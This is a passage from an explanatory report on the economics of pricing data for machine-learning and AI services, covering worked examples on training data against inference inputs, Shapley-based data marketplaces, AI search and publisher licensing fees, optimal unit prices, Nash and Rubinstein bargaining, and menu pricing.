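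### Choosing both quantities at once

Let $T$ be the number of predictions the provider makes before it replaces the model, and $v$ the value of raising the accuracy of one prediction from 0 to 1, so that $V=vT$. The provider buys $n$ units of training data at price $c$ and $m$ input records per prediction at price $d$. Its profit is

$$\pi=T\,v\,q(n,m)-c\,n-T\,d\,m.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $n$ and $m$ to zero gives

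$$T\,v\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial n}=c,\qquad v\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial m}=d.$$

The number of predictions, $T$, cancels out of the condition for inputs because the extra revenue and extra cost of one more record per prediction are both proportional to $T$. The condition for training data is the earlier rule with $V=vT$, so a higher $T$ leads the provider to buy more training data, as a lower price would. The provider changes the number of input records per prediction, $m$, only if better training changes the value of an input record.

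As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a correct lending decision is worth 10, a hundred past loans cost 10, and a credit record on an applicant costs 0.25. With $n$ hundred past loans and $m$ records per applicant (at least one), accuracy is

$$q=0.95-\frac{0.2}{\sqrt n}-\frac{0.1}{m}.$$

For inputs, $10\times0.1/m^2=0.25$, so the lender buys two records per applicant at any $T$. For training data, $T\,n^{-3/2}=10$, so $n=(T/10)^{2/3}$.

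| Applicants | Past loans bought | Cost of past loans | Cost of credit records | Training share of spending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 80.0% |
| 1,250 | 2,500 | 250 | 625 | 29% | 86.0% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% | 88.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 2% | 89.8% |

As the service grows, the lender buys more past loans, but spending on credit records grows faster, so the share spent on past loans shrinks. That share shrinks even faster if the learning curve is exponential and stays constant if it is logarithmic.

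A third credit record would add 0.17 per applicant on average, less than its price. But if all of that gain comes from the one-third of applicants close to the cut-off, the record is worth 0.50 for each of them, and the lender should buy it for those applicants only.

The model also can't learn to use credit records unless the past loans include them. If historical records also cost 0.25 each, a hundred past loans with two records each cost 60 instead of 10. With 10,000 applicants, the best training set then shrinks from 10,000 loans to about 3,000.

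### When one kind of data makes the other more valuable

In the lending example, training doesn't affect the value of a credit record. More generally, training data and prediction inputs are complements if $\partial^2q/\partial n\,\partial m$ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. A provider with more predictions to make buys more inputs per prediction if the two are complements, and fewer if they are substitutes.

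Training data and input records are complements when a model needs training to use its inputs. Suppose accuracy is $0.6+0.3\times\frac{n}{n+10}\times\frac{m}{m+1}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data and $m$ is the number of input records. The first input record adds 7.5 percentage points if the model has 10 units of training data and 13.5 points if it has 90. If a correct prediction is worth 10 and a record costs 1, only the provider with 90 units should buy it. A provider that has neither kind of data and tests one purchase at a time would not buy either, because each is worthless without the other in this formula.

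Historical data and live readings are substitutes when they carry the same information. If a forecast has a variance of 100 and a live sensor reading has a noise variance of 400, the reading reduces the forecast's variance by 20, according to the formula from Ray Chaudhury and colleagues. If the provider first buys enough historical data to lower the variance to 50, the same reading reduces it by only 5.6.

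An article that a chatbot retrieves can complement its training or substitute for it. A better-trained model may get more out of the article, but it may also have learned the same facts in training. No training set can replace an article about events after training ended, though. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat how data combines with other inputs to production as an open question, and note that firm-level records of training data, performance and revenue aren't public.

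A provider can test whether the inputs and training data are complements by measuring accuracy with a small and a large training set, each with and without the inputs. They are complements over that range if the inputs add more accuracy with the large set. Results from data-rich firms may not apply to a provider with little data. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (2024) distinguishes between firms sharing predictions on past cases and sharing them on new ones. Its main analysis assumes unlimited past data, and it cautions that the results may change significantly with few samples.

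### A marketplace that charges for accuracy

Unlike in the cases so far, the provider often doesn't know how much each input helps, especially when many sellers offer overlapping data. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) designs a market for this case. In its example, shops sell minute-by-minute visitor counts to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand for its stock. The company can't tell what any one shop's counts are worth, but it knows what forecasting errors cost. Zhang and colleagues call the design the first two-sided marketplace for trading training data directly. The company in effect also buys prediction data, since each new forecast needs recent visitor counts.

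The market works in seven steps:

1. It sets a price for accuracy before the buyer arrives.
2. The buyer submits its past demand figures and a bid, which is the amount it would pay per unit of extra accuracy.
3. If the bid is at least the price, the market uses all the data as it is. If the bid is lower, the market degrades the data, for example by adding random noise in proportion to the shortfall.
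4. It trains a model on that data and gives the buyer predictions. The buyer never receives the data.
5. The buyer pays according to the accuracy gained.
6. The market divides the payment among the sellers by contribution.
7. It updates the price for the next buyer.

The payment follows a rule from Myerson, whose auction theory Jiao and colleagues also used. If $G(z)$ is the accuracy gained at a bid of $z$, a buyer who bids $b$ pays

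$$b\,G(b)-\int_0^b G(z)\,dz.$$

Suppose the price is 1,000 per percentage point, and the gain rises linearly from 0 points at a bid of 0 to 10 points at a bid of 1,000. A company that values a point at 600 and bids 600 gains 6 points, worth 3,600 to it, and pays 1,800, which leaves it with 1,800. Bidding 1,000 would bring 10 points, worth 6,000, for a payment of 5,000, which would leave it with 1,000. Bidding 400 would leave it with 1,600. Its best bid is therefore its true value, and if the data doesn't improve its forecasts at any bid, it pays nothing.

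Dividing the payment among sellers is harder. If each seller is paid for the accuracy lost when its data is removed, two shops selling identical counts both earn nothing, because removing either one changes nothing. Agarwal and colleagues start from the Shapley value, which averages what a seller's data adds over every order in which the sellers could join. The two shops then get half each, but if one of them lists a second copy of its data, its share rises to two thirds.

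To prevent this, the market cuts each seller's share according to how closely its data resembles the rest. In the paper's example, copying now lowers the copier's share of the payment from 18 to 9 percent. But the penalty also reduces what honest sellers receive. Even before any copying, the two shops together receive only 37 percent of the payment, and copying cuts the honest shop's share from 18 to 4.5 percent. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and fully resist copying.

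Calculating the shares also takes a lot of computing time. The paper estimates them from random orders of the sellers. By its formula, guaranteeing with 95 percent probability that every share is within five points of its true value takes about 74,000 orders for 100 sellers, or millions of training runs for one buyer. This is a worst-case bound and probably far more than necessary, but even a small fraction of those runs would be too many for models that are slow to train.

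The market picks a price at random from a list of candidates and, after each sale, gives more weight to the prices that would have earned more. Average revenue approaches what the best fixed price would have earned. Even the best fixed price may be a poor one, though, because it applies to all the data. If one buyer would pay 10 for dataset A and another would pay 6 for dataset B, separate prices earn 16, while a single price earns at most 12.

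The design largely avoids the verification paradox, since buyers pay for measured results and never see the records. But it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that buyers value every point of accuracy equally, describe their prediction task honestly, come to the market once and don't care who else uses the data. It also assumes that sellers already have their data, have no privacy concerns and accept a price they don't set.

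### What AI systems pay to look things up

AI search engines and chatbots now buy prediction data, or take it without paying, on a very large scale. Digiday reports that visits by bots collecting training data fell by about 15 percent from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, while visits by bots fetching pages to answer questions rose by about 33 percent. The figures come from TollBit, a company that helps websites charge bots. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes training as fading from AI companies' deals with publishers.

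Some of the prices are public. OpenAI and Google list what they charge developers whose models search the web. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) gives the minimum charge under Pay Per Crawl, a system run by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that lets websites bill AI crawlers. TollBit (2026), which has an interest in making paid access look cheap, gives the top price charged by services that scrape pages despite sites' defenses.

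| What the buyer pays for | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Web search by an OpenAI model | $10, plus the model's usual rate for reading the results |
| Google Search by a Gemini 3 model | $14, after 5,000 free searches a month |
| Page fetched through Pay Per Crawl | publisher's choice, at least $1 |
| Page from a scraping service | up to $22.50 |

At 10 dollars per 1,000 searches, $d$ is 0.01. The firm in the earlier example, which loses 0.40 on each misrouted message, should run a search for every message only if that raises accuracy by more than 2.5 percentage points. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 post for Cloudflare, expects software agents to search dozens of times for a single question. Thirty searches would cost 0.30, which only makes sense for answers worth much more than a sorted message.

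A charge per page fetched often works like a price for training data rather than prediction data because, as Rijo points out, a crawler that stores a copy of a page pays once, however many answers it serves from that copy. A page fetched once for 0.001 dollars and used in 1,000 answers costs a millionth of a dollar per answer. The publisher earns nothing extra from a popular page, while the AI company may pay repeatedly for pages it never uses. Conroy estimates that more than half of crawling by well-behaved bots is re-fetching pages that haven't changed.

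Cloudflare has begun moving from Pay Per Crawl to what it calls Pay Per Use. In one trial, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results. In another, You.com lets agents pay for a single premium item when they need it. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either trial.

Google is testing payment by contribution, a method closest to the design by Agarwal and colleagues. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google pays when it judges that a publisher's content "significantly" contributed to an AI answer. Pages that only confirm facts, or that Google links to after writing the answer, earn nothing.

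*Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google pays one publisher more than $1 million a year, while several smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. As the buyer, Google decides how much it owes and hasn't disclosed its formula, so outsiders can't check whether the payments reflect what the content adds. In the Agarwal marketplace, an intermediary measures contribution by a published rule.

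Yahoo licenses content for its AI search engine, Scout, through the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses many publishers' content together. Yahoo became the collective's first customer in November 2026. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, and that publishers earn according to how Scout uses their content.

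With this kind of fee, using one more article costs the provider only the computing needed to read it, so $d$ is close to zero and the provider has little reason to limit how many articles it uses. But the provider also gives up part of every gain in revenue, including gains from training data it paid for in full. If the fee is a share $s$ of revenue, the condition for training data becomes $(1-s)\,T\,v\,\partial q/\partial n=c$. The consultancy Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. At a share of 25 percent, the lender in the earlier example would buy 17 percent fewer past loans.

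## What price per unit the seller should set

The collector chooses the unit price $c$, which the calculations so far took as given. At a higher price, the collector earns more per unit but sells fewer units. Niyato and colleagues write the collector's profit as $c\,n(c)$, where $n(c)$ is the number of units the provider buys under the rule $Vq'(n)=c$. The best price maximizes this profit.

It is often easier to choose the quantity instead. To sell $n$ units, the collector has to set the price at the value of the last one, $Vq'(n)$, so its revenue is $V\,n\,q'(n)$. Selling another unit brings in that unit's price but lowers the price of all the others. The two effects cancel where

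$$q'(n)+n\,q''(n)=0.$$

### The text-sorting service

Abu Alsheikh and colleagues fix the price of posts at 0.1 and don't solve for the collector's best price. The figures below come from applying the condition above to their fitted curve, with $V=12.5$ and assuming that copying is free.

1. At price $c$, the provider buys $\ln(0.841/c)/0.114$ units.
2. The collector's revenue is $c\,\ln(0.841/c)/0.114$.
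3. The derivative is zero when $\ln(0.841/c)=1$, so the best price is $0.841/e=0.309$.
4. The provider buys $1/0.114=8.77$ units, about 1,650 posts, and pays 2.71. Its accuracy is 66.7 percent.

At a price of 0.1, the provider buys 18.7 units and pays 1.87. The collector earns more by tripling the price, even though it then sells less than half as much. The price doesn't have to be exact, because charging 0.4 would reduce the collector's revenue by only 4 percent.

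Economists express the same condition through the price elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in quantity when the price rises by one percent. At a price of 0.1, the elasticity is 0.47, so a one percent price rise reduces sales by only about half a percent and increases revenue. At 0.309, the elasticity is 1. A collector that sells to the same provider repeatedly could test this without estimating a learning curve, by raising the price a little and checking whether sales fall by a larger percentage than the price rose.

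The calculation also assumes that the collector can commit to its price. Once the provider has bought 8.77 units, the collector could offer another 8.77 at 0.114 each and earn 1.00 more. A provider that expects this will buy less at first and wait for the second offer.

### The 2016 simulation

Niyato and colleagues simulated a market of 500 users, using the fraction curve for the support vector machine. Solving their equations gives a best price for the collector of about 4.87 per unit. At that price, the provider buys 8.0 units, pays 38.9 and keeps a profit of 13.9.

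They then increased $g$, the parameter that sets how fast accuracy improves with data. The provider asked for less data, and the collector could charge more for each unit. This amounts to a change of units, because accuracy depends only on the product $gn$. If $g$ doubles, half as much data gives the same accuracy, so the best price doubles, the best quantity halves, and the collector's revenue stays the same.

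The same is true of the exponential curve, because the collector's best revenue, $Va_2/e$, doesn't depend on the speed of learning. A collector with free copying and plenty of data therefore earns more when data raises the accuracy the model can eventually reach or when the provider has more customers, but not when each record becomes more informative.

Better records earn the collector more when supply is short. If the collector had only four units of posts, it would sell all of them at 0.53 each and earn 2.13. If the model learned twice as fast from each unit, the collector would earn 2.70 from the same four units.

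The mistake in the 2016 revenue formula, which makes revenue grow with the square of accuracy, also changes the collector's best price. With revenue of $Mq/4$ and the same curve, that price is about 9.4 instead of 4.87. The provider then buys 3.7 units, and the collector earns 34.7.

### Adding a cost per unit

If each unit costs $w$ to collect, the collector maximizes $(c-w)\,n(c)$. The best price then satisfies

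$$\frac{c-w}{c}=\frac{1}{\text{elasticity}}.$$

For the exponential curve, this becomes $a_3n=1-w/c$. If each unit of posts costs 0.1 to gather, the best price rises from 0.309 to 0.398, the provider buys 6.6 units, and the collector earns 1.95 after costs. The collector passes on most of the cost, but not all, because a higher price reduces sales.

Only costs that depend on this sale belong in $w$. Money already spent on recording trips or labelling posts doesn't, although before collecting any data, the collector must expect to recover that money. If ten similar providers will buy the same records, each one's share of the cost is a tenth of the total.

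The seller's costs can also include payments to the people the data describes. Bo and Chang (2025), in *Privacy Data Pricing*, model a firm that sells statistics about personal records and adds random noise to protect privacy. The seller sets the general price level, and the buyer chooses how much noise to accept. The price is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, while the compensation owed to individuals is inversely proportional to its square root. Halving the variance therefore doubles the price but raises compensation by about 41 percent.

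When answers are very noisy, the price formula would not cover the compensation, so the seller charges only the compensation and makes no profit. Stronger privacy concerns can raise prices in this model, but the seller's revenue falls if prices go too high.

### How the learning curve decides the price

The exponential curve gives a neat answer, but other curves that fit similar measurements do not.

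| Curve | Price elasticity of demand | Units to sell | Unit price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $a_1-a_2e^{-a_3n}$ | $1/(a_3n)$ | $1/a_3$ | $Va_2a_3/e$ | $Va_2/e$ |
| Fraction, $1-k/(1+gn)$ | $(1+gn)/(2gn)$ | $1/g$ | $Vkg/4$ | $Vk/4$ |
| Logarithmic, $a+b\ln n$ | 1 | any number | any that supply allows | $Vb$ |
| Power law, $Z-An^{-B}$ | $1/(1+B)$ | as few as the buyer will accept | as high as the buyer will accept | depends on the outside option |

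With the logarithmic taxi curve from Jiao and colleagues, any unit price above about 0.2 earns the collector the same 19.75. At 0.1, the provider would buy all the data and pay only 10. If collecting the data has any cost, the collector does best to sell only a handful of trips at a very high unit price.

In practice, the collector's minimum order prevents this. If the minimum is one unit, about 11,600 trips, a provider that can offer no service without data would pay up to 1,236 for it, more than 60 times what the collector earns when the provider can buy any fraction of a unit. On this curve, the minimum order affects the collector's earnings far more than the price per trip does.

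Under a power law, demand is inelastic (its elasticity is below 1), so the collector earns more every time it raises the price, until the provider is about to buy nothing. For example, suppose accuracy follows the hand-fitted curve from earlier, $0.78-0.18\,n^{-0.585}$ with $n$ in hundreds of records, and $V$ is 10,000. Suppose also that the new model would replace a set of hand-written rules that the provider already has and that is right 60 percent of the time.

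The most the collector can charge is then about 302 per hundred records. At that price, the provider buys 220 records for 664, which is exactly what raising its accuracy from 60 to 66.6 percent is worth, so it gains nothing from the purchase. Unlimited data would have been worth 1,800. The collector gets $B/(1+B)$ of that, or 37 percent, and the other 63 percent is lost because the provider buys so little.

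The best price changes again if the provider already holds comparable data, because it can then do without the first few records, which are the most valuable. Under a power law, the collector should sell another $n_0/B$ units to a provider that already holds $n_0$. A provider with 100 records would buy 171 more at 217 per hundred, paying 371 in total. In the taxi example, the advice reverses if the provider already holds one unit, and the collector should lower its price until the provider buys all the remaining trips.

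These differences make the formulas hard to apply. Measured curves for language and image models often follow power laws, for which the best price depends on the accuracy the provider would get with very little data, the part of the curve that researchers measure least often. The formula $Va_2a_3/e$ gives a precise price only because it assumes a curve shape that the data may not support.

### Who gets the value of the data

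For the text-sorting service, copying the data is free and unlimited data would raise the provider's revenue by $Va_2=7.375$. When the collector sets the unit price that earns it the most, it gets $1/e$ of this gain, or 37 percent, and the provider keeps 26 percent. Neither gets the other 37 percent, worth 2.71.

The lost part is the value of the units after the first 8.77. Each would improve the service and cost nothing to copy, but is worth less than 0.309 to the provider, so the collector would have to cut its price on the units it already sells to sell more. Subscribers also lose about 1.36, because the service is right 67 percent of the time when it could be right 88 percent.

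A fixed fee for the whole dataset avoids this. The provider can buy all the data or none, and it accepts any fee up to its total gain. The collector could therefore earn up to 7.375, or 2.7 times what it earns at the best unit price, and the service would reach its highest accuracy.

If each unit costs 0.1 to collect, the collector can charge 0.1 per unit plus a fixed fee. The provider then buys 18.7 units and would pay a fee of up to 4.63, all of which is profit for the collector. The best unit price without a fee earns a profit of 1.95. *How to Sell a Dataset?* finds that a fixed fee plus a price per record comes close to the best possible scheme even when buyers differ.

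### What the collector has to know

To charge the full fee, the collector needs three things:

- the accuracy the provider would reach with the data, on its own customers' cases;
- the accuracy it would have without the data;
- the value of accuracy, $V$.

The collector is well placed to learn the first, since it has the whole dataset and can train models on it. The other two are private, but a purchase at a known unit price reveals some of this private information. If the curve is known, a provider that buys 18.7 units at a unit price of 0.1 reveals that its $V$ is 12.5. A provider that expects to negotiate again therefore has a reason to buy less.

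A fee is riskier than a unit price when the collector has to guess the provider's total gain. Suppose the collector knows the shape of the curve but thinks the gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 3.69 and 11.06. The best fee is 5.53, which the provider accepts three times in four, so average revenue is 4.15. The best unit price is 0.296, which earns 2.59 on average. The fee still earns more, but uncertainty reduces its average revenue by 44 percent, compared with 4 percent for the unit price.

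Either scheme can fail if the provider already has data. A provider that holds ten comparable units of posts would gain only 2.36 from the rest, so it would refuse a fee of 5.53. It would also buy nothing at 0.309 per unit, because the next unit is worth 0.27 to it.

### If the provider can only guess

The figure of 7.375 assumes that the provider has 29.4 percent accuracy with no data, a doubtful value taken from the fitted curve. If the provider instead starts from the 5 percent it would get by guessing, and the curve is correct from one unit onwards, the full dataset is worth $12.5\times(0.884-0.05)=10.425$.

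The collector's best unit price changes much more than this. If the smallest order is one unit, the collector can sell just that unit for its full value of 3.84, which earns 42 percent more than selling 8.77 units at 0.309 each.

| Provider's accuracy without data | What the collector offers | Collector gets | Provider gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.4% | 0.309 per unit | 2.71 (37%) | 1.95 (26%) | 2.71 (37%) |
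| 5% | 0.309 per unit | 2.71 (26%) | 5.00 (48%) | 2.71 (26%) |
| 5% | 3.84 per unit | 3.84 (37%) | 0 | 6.58 (63%) |
| 5% | whole dataset for a fee | up to 10.425 | the rest | 0 |

The outcome in the third row is the worst for everyone except the collector, with the provider paying all it can for a service that is wrong almost two thirds of the time.

### When neither side can name the price

The collector can set its best price only if the provider has to take it or leave it. But buyers start many deals, so *Share*, by Bi, Liu and colleagues, reverses the order of the game. They argue that a sale usually begins with a buyer's request because firms such as car dealers don't regard selling data as their main business. In their model, the buyer names a price for the finished analysis, a broker then names a price for the data, and each seller decides how much noise to add to its records.

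In the simple market described here, a buyer who moved first could offer the collector almost nothing, because copying the data costs nothing. Bi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that sellers have a privacy cost, so sellers respond to a low price with worse data. Like Niyato and colleagues, Bi and colleagues assume complete information.

If neither side can dictate terms, they bargain. A common way to predict the result is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. When they can divide a fixed sum of money in any way, this means splitting it equally. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) uses the solution to study how the developer of a general-purpose AI model and a firm that adapts the model might share revenue.

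The terms the two sides bargain over matter as much as how hard they bargain. The table shows the Nash solution for the text-sorting service, with the 29.4 percent starting accuracy.

| Arrangement | Units sold | Collector | Provider | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector names a unit price | 8.8 | 2.71 | 1.95 | 2.71 |
| They negotiate only the unit price | 17.0 | 2.06 | 4.25 | 1.06 |
| They negotiate price and quantity together | all | 3.69 | 3.69 | 0 |
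| Collector names a fee for everything | all | 7.375 | 0 | 0 |

Both sides do better when they negotiate the whole deal than when the collector names a unit price. But the collector should not negotiate the unit price alone, because it would earn less than if it announced one.

*Pricing Mechanism in Information Goods* (2018) reaches a similar result for a data provider and an app developer that share an app's revenue, where the data provider also benefits from users' feedback data. If the two negotiate only their revenue shares, the app's price doesn't maximize their joint profit. Negotiating the price as well maximizes that profit, which they split equally.

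### Bargaining over time

The Nash solution predicts the division but doesn't describe the negotiation. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the negotiation as two sides taking turns making offers, where every delay reduces the deal's value to both. Let $\delta_s$ be the fraction of a deal's value that survives one round of delay for the seller, and $\delta_b$ the same for the buyer. This fraction is close to 1 for a patient party.

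Suppose the seller makes the first offer and asks for a share $x$ of the gain. If the buyer refuses, it makes the next offer and offers the seller $y$.

1. The buyer needs to offer the seller only as much as it could get by waiting another round, so $y=\delta_s x$.
2. The seller, in turn, has to leave the buyer what the buyer could get by waiting, so $1-x=\delta_b(1-y)$.
3. Solving the two equations gives

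$$x=\frac{1-\delta_b}{1-\delta_s\delta_b}.$$

The buyer accepts at once because it gains nothing by waiting. If both fractions are 0.95, the seller gets 51 percent, which is 3.78 for the text-sorting data. If the buyer's fraction falls to 0.9, perhaps because it has a product launch to meet, the seller gets 69 percent, or 5.09. A buyer that can't wait at all has $\delta_b=0$ and gives up everything, just as it would by accepting the highest fixed fee.

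Zhang and colleagues describe a use of this model in which a seller and a buyer negotiate the price of data together with the amount of noise added to protect privacy. They consider bargaining theory a promising but little-studied approach to data markets.

*Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (Mi, Han and Chen, 2025) extends it to several sellers and buyers. The buyers form an alliance that bargains with each seller over the seller's entire dataset. Each buyer first divides its budget among the sellers according to how much each dataset improves its model. The buyer's satisfaction with a dataset combines that improvement, which has a weight of 42 percent, with scores for accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness.

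Satisfaction sets the alliance's patience, since a buyer that likes the data wants it sooner. In the simplest case, where the buyers are sure the seller will ask a high price, the agreed price is

$$P=r_s+\frac{1-\delta_b}{1-\delta_s\delta_b}\,(r_b-r_s),$$

where $r_s$ is the lowest price the seller would accept and $r_b$ is the alliance's budget for that dataset. The seller gets Rubinstein's share of the gap between them. (When Mi and colleagues introduce the original model, the second share they print is what the seller would get if the buyer offered first. It isn't the buyer's share unless both are equally patient.)

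The model was tested on ten topics from 20 Newsgroups, with four simulated sellers and four buyers. In some runs, seller 1 was the only source of one topic. The table shows how far each price rose above the seller's minimum.

| Seller 1's data | What buyers want | Seller 1's gain | Other sellers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of all data, including the exclusive topic | different topics | 1,132 | 48 to 66 |
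| Same | every topic | 584 | 331 to 502 |
| Only the exclusive topic | different topics | 296 | 183 to 226 |
| Same | every topic | 25 | 366 to 373 |
| 25% of all data, nothing exclusive | different topics | 218 | 231 to 521 |
| Same | every topic | 333 | 329 to 401 |

Exclusive data was worth most when it came with other data and some buyers particularly needed it. In the fourth row it was worth very little, because buyers who wanted every topic spent most of their budgets on the larger datasets. Mi and colleagues suggest that a seller in this position should raise its minimum price or add more topics. They also found that a more transparent trading platform makes buyers more patient, which lowers prices.

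The smaller differences in the table mean little. In the fifth row, four sellers with equal amounts of the same topics gained between 218 and 521, although the paper reports no significant difference. The simulation draws minimum prices, patience and quality scores at random, which is enough to produce such gaps.

The assumption about patience also strongly favors the sellers. Under the paper's formula, the fraction of a deal's value that a buyer keeps after one round of delay starts at 0.5 and falls as the buyer's satisfaction rises. At a satisfaction of 0.5, the buyer keeps less than 3 percent. With a minimum price of 300, a budget of 900 and a patient seller, the price would then be about 898. But real companies can wait a few weeks for a dataset. A buyer would also have an incentive to tell the platform that it was dissatisfied, to get a lower price.

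### Uncertain value, exclusivity and payment by results

Both bargaining models become harder to use when neither side knows what the data is worth. *Bargaining over Data* (Ray, Menon and Mookerjee, 2020) studies whether the seller should then give a demonstration. A demonstration can clearly help when the buyer underestimates the data's value, and it may rescue a negotiation that would otherwise fail. A seller with a fairly valuable outside option can also gain from one even when the buyer's estimate isn't too low. If demonstrations are expensive, the seller can reveal only part of what it knows.

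A data collector can usually sell the same data to two buyers, so the second buyer's offer gives it no leverage over the first unless it promises exclusivity. By contrast, someone selling a house can sell it to only one buyer, so another buyer's offer raises the price.

Suppose a dataset is worth 10 to either of two rivals if only one has it, and 6 to each if both do. If the collector sells to both and splits the gain from each sale equally with the buyer, it earns 6. If it offers one rival exclusivity, it can threaten to sell to the other for 5 instead, so it gets that 5 plus half of the remaining 5, or 7.5. The collector therefore prefers exclusivity, even though the data then creates 10 of value instead of 12.

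*Bargaining over Data and Analytics*, a study from April 2026, finds that sellers with weak bargaining power tend to gain more from selling to several buyers or including analysis with the data, while those with strong bargaining power are more likely to do well by selling the data alone.

Payment can also depend on how much the data improves the model. *A Bargaining-based Approach for Feature Trading in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) considers two firms that hold different information about the same people and train a model together without exchanging the records. The buyer offers a base fee, a rate for each unit of improvement and a maximum payment. The seller then chooses which information to contribute. When they agree on terms, the maximum equals the payment due for the promised improvement.

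For the text-sorting service, a contract could pay the collector 0.74 plus 0.05 for each percentage point of accuracy gained, up to 3.69. If the posts raise accuracy by the full 59 points, the collector gets half the value of the improvement. If they raise it by only 20 points, the provider pays 1.74 for an improvement worth 2.50 and still gains. The two sides can sign without agreeing on the learning curve, but they need to agree on who measures accuracy and on which test cases.

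## Charging different prices for different amounts

A collector that knows exactly how much one buyer would gain from the data can take nearly all of that gain with a fixed fee. With several buyers, it usually has to publish one price list for all of them. It may know from experience that some buyers have many customers, some have little to spend and others already hold large archives, but it can't tell which kind is placing an order. Asking doesn't help, because every buyer would claim to have little to spend.

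A seller can offer different amounts of data at different prices and let buyers choose among them, which economists call screening. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (Zhang, Beltrán and Liu, 2023) describes the usual alternatives to a single unit price. Under a two-part tariff, a buyer pays a fixed fee for an initial quota and a unit price beyond it. Tiered pricing sets different unit prices for different quantities. AggData, which sells lists of business locations, offers single datasets at fixed prices, bundles at a discount and a subscription to everything it has.

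### Two buyers and three price lists

Suppose two providers want the posts for text sorting, copying is free, and both start from the fitted curve's 29.4 percent accuracy. One of them, the basic buyer, has 50 customers and would gain 7.375 from the full dataset. The table shows the most the collector can earn for each of four ways the other buyer could differ from the basic buyer.

| The other buyer | One unit price | One fee for everything | Small or full dataset |
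|---|---|---|---|
| has 80 customers | 6.86 | 14.75 | 14.75 |
| already holds ten comparable units | 3.07 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| can spend only 2 | 4.71 | 7.38 | 9.38 |
| has 80 customers, while the basic buyer's simple model gains 5 at most and learns quickly | 5.98 | 11.80 | 16.12 |

In the first row, the larger buyer would gain 11.80 from the full dataset, and the collector sells it to both buyers for 7.375. Suppose the collector also offers a small dataset that provides a share $s$ of the full improvement. The smaller buyer would pay $7.375s$ for it. The larger buyer would come out $4.425s$ ahead by buying the small one instead, so the collector has to price the full dataset at least that far below 11.80. Each increase in $s$ earns more than it loses, so the collector does best by selling the full dataset to both. If the larger buyer's gain were more than twice the smaller one's, each increase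 would lose money and the collector should sell to the larger buyer alone, so a small version doesn't help in either case.

A buyer who already holds data values additional data less, just as a buyer with fewer customers would. On an exponential accuracy curve, already holding ten units reduces the value of any further data by 68 percent, so the collector does better to sell only to the buyer with no data, at a price of 7.375.

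A menu helps when one buyer can spend only 2. The collector offers that buyer 2.8 units, which are worth exactly 2, at a price of 2, and charges 7.375 for the full dataset. The richer buyer gains nothing by switching to the smaller dataset, so both buyers pay all they can.

A menu also helps in the last row, where the basic buyer's model improves as $5(1-e^{-0.5n})$. Four units give the basic buyer most of the possible gain but give the larger buyer comparatively little. The collector can charge 4.32 for the four units and still get the full 11.80 from the larger buyer. So a small dataset is worth offering when it suits its intended buyer better than it suits the buyer who should take the large one, or when some buyers can't afford more.

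Real datasets differ in ways other than size, such as freshness or detail. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) studies digital goods that vary in several ways, such as cloud servers with different processors, memory and storage. The best menu for such goods can be very large, even when costs and values are linear.

### Why large orders usually get a discount

*Screening Under Competition* (2026) credits the standard theory of such price lists to Mussa and Rosen (1978) and Maskin and Riley (1984). In the Maskin and Riley version, buyers want different quantities, and each additional unit is worth less to them and costs the seller something to supply. Larger orders then typically have a lower price per unit.

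Suppose the collector again sells to the buyers with 50 and 80 customers, and owes the people who wrote the posts a royalty of 0.1 per unit sold.

1. The larger buyer gets 22.8 units, the amount at which its last unit is worth exactly the royalty.
2. The smaller buyer gets 10.6 units, although 18.7 would be best if it were the only buyer. Each unit in the small package makes that package more tempting to the larger buyer, so the collector stops early.
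3. The smaller buyer pays 5.18, which is all its package is worth to it. The larger one pays 7.81, just low enough that it doesn't prefer the small package.

The small package costs 0.49 per unit and the large one 0.34. The larger buyer pays only 0.22 for each of its 12.2 extra units, because the collector wants it to keep buying until another unit is worth no more than the royalty. Profit is 9.65, compared with 9.26 for the best single package and 5.30 for the best unit price. Most of the improvement over a unit price comes from offering one package, and adding a second raises profit by only 4 percent.

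Sellers of information may also offer volume discounts when their customers differ in how urgently they need an answer. For this case, *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (Zhong, 2025) finds that the most profitable scheme gives everyone the same service and sells different usage caps for flat fees, as AI subscriptions do. Under some conditions, the price per unit falls as the cap rises.

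### A price that rises with volume

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, who mainly study rival sellers, give an example of the opposite schedule, in which the price per row rises with the amount bought. A seller with a table of one million rows charges 5 dollars per million for the first 400,000 rows and 8 dollars per million for the rest.

| Rows bought | Total price | Average price per million |
|---|---|---|
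| 200,000 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 400,000 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| 700,000 | $4.40 | $6.29 |
| 1,000,000 | $6.80 | $6.80 |

The seller could list the blocks as separate products, since any buyer would take the cheaper rows first.

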